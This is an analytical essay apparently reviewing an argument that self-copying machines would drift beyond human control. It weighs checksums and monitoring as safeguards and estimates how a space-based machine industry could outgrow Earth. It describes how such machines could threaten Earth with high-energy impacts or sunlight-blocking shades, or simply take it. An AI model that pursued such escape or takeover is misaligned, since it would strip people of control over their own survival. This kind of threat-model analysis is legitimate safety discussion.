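Ellen illustrates the fourth step with chipmaking, which involves melting material at over 1,400°C. (The post refers to silicon dioxide, but that is the melting point of silicon.) The example is weak because a furnace's thick walls keep its heat inside, and chip factories run their clean rooms at about 21°C. Machines need extreme conditions only in small spaces, which are easy to wall off. Waste heat from a very large industry is a better example because walls can't contain it forever, but it would be a problem even if the machines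 never evolved.

A commenter on Ellen's post objected that an AI that cared about people could run most of its industry on planets where nobody lives. The commenter also argued that engineering already works much faster than natural selection, and that copies of the AI could check one another's software and switch off any copy whose software had changed. Ellen replied that such checks can catch a flipped bit but can't be extended to a neural network's mistakes or to the combined effects of a whole industry. He also thought the commenter was assuming the conclusion by supposing that the AI would stay friendly.

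The commenter seems right about software. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases, and as Hintze points out, exact copies can't evolve. Ellen has a stronger case about industry, because a checksum can't check the effects of ten thousand mines, and human industry changed the atmosphere unintentionally.

But people did notice the rise in carbon dioxide, and they have measured it continuously since 1958. Ellen calls it misleading to focus on things that are easy to measure, such as temperature and pressure, because countless subtler conditions matter too. An AI that cared about people could instead watch whether they were getting ill, without having to list all those conditions. Ellen gives reasons why selection among machines would be fast, including that they could copy hardware within days or months, but gives no calculation for the figure of 500 years.

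Ellen and Landry's argument works better against the idea that all the machines would leave. Like the rabbits in Australia, a population of machines would have no single will. If 99% of them moved to the asteroids, the 1% that stayed could multiply and fill the space the others left. So the argument plausibly explains how a machine industry would change if it were neglected, but it doesn't show that nobody could manage one.

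### One planet and a much larger industry

People who stayed on Earth would have to limit their own industry to keep the planet habitable. If they accepted 2°C of warming from waste heat, they could use about 1,220 terawatts, not counting solar power that added no heat. The Sun gives off about 300 billion times as much power.

The gap between industry in space and industry on Earth would become serious long before machines used the whole Sun. If the two started at the same size, and industry in space doubled every year while Earth's stayed level, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years and over 500,000 times larger after 19. The second ratio is roughly that between the economies of the United States and Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people.

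Defenders often need fewer resources than attackers, as Hanson assumes for colonies in space. If they need only one part in A, their advantage lasts for

log₂ A

doublings of the attacker's industry, starting from equal size. An advantage of 100 to 1 would disappear in fewer than seven doublings, and one of 10,000 to 1 in just over 13.

Earth is also in a bad position for a fight with anyone in space. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes 63 megajoules, while a kilogram falling from far away reaches the top of the atmosphere with at least that much energy, about 15 times as much as a kilogram of TNT. Anyone can predict where Earth will be, whereas machines could spread out and move. Being adapted to air and rain wouldn't help people much, because the machines could make Earth uninhabitable without landing on it.

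The machines could also control how much sunlight reaches Earth. A few million square kilometres of thin shades between Earth and the Sun could block 1% of Earth's sunlight, enough to cancel the 2.4 watts per square metre of waste heat. Friendly machines could use such shades to keep Earth comfortable, but a larger set would freeze it, so unless people controlled the shades, their climate would depend on whoever did.

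People could reduce all these dangers by building their own large industry in space. But they would need machines to run it, and those machines would have to stay loyal while working far from anyone who could correct them.

A much larger machine industry wouldn't have to attack people to be safe from them. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to ensure that humans were almost never a serious nuisance. Such an industry would need only a small share of its resources to guard Earth, spare it or take it. By then, people on Earth could do very little to change which of these the machines chose.
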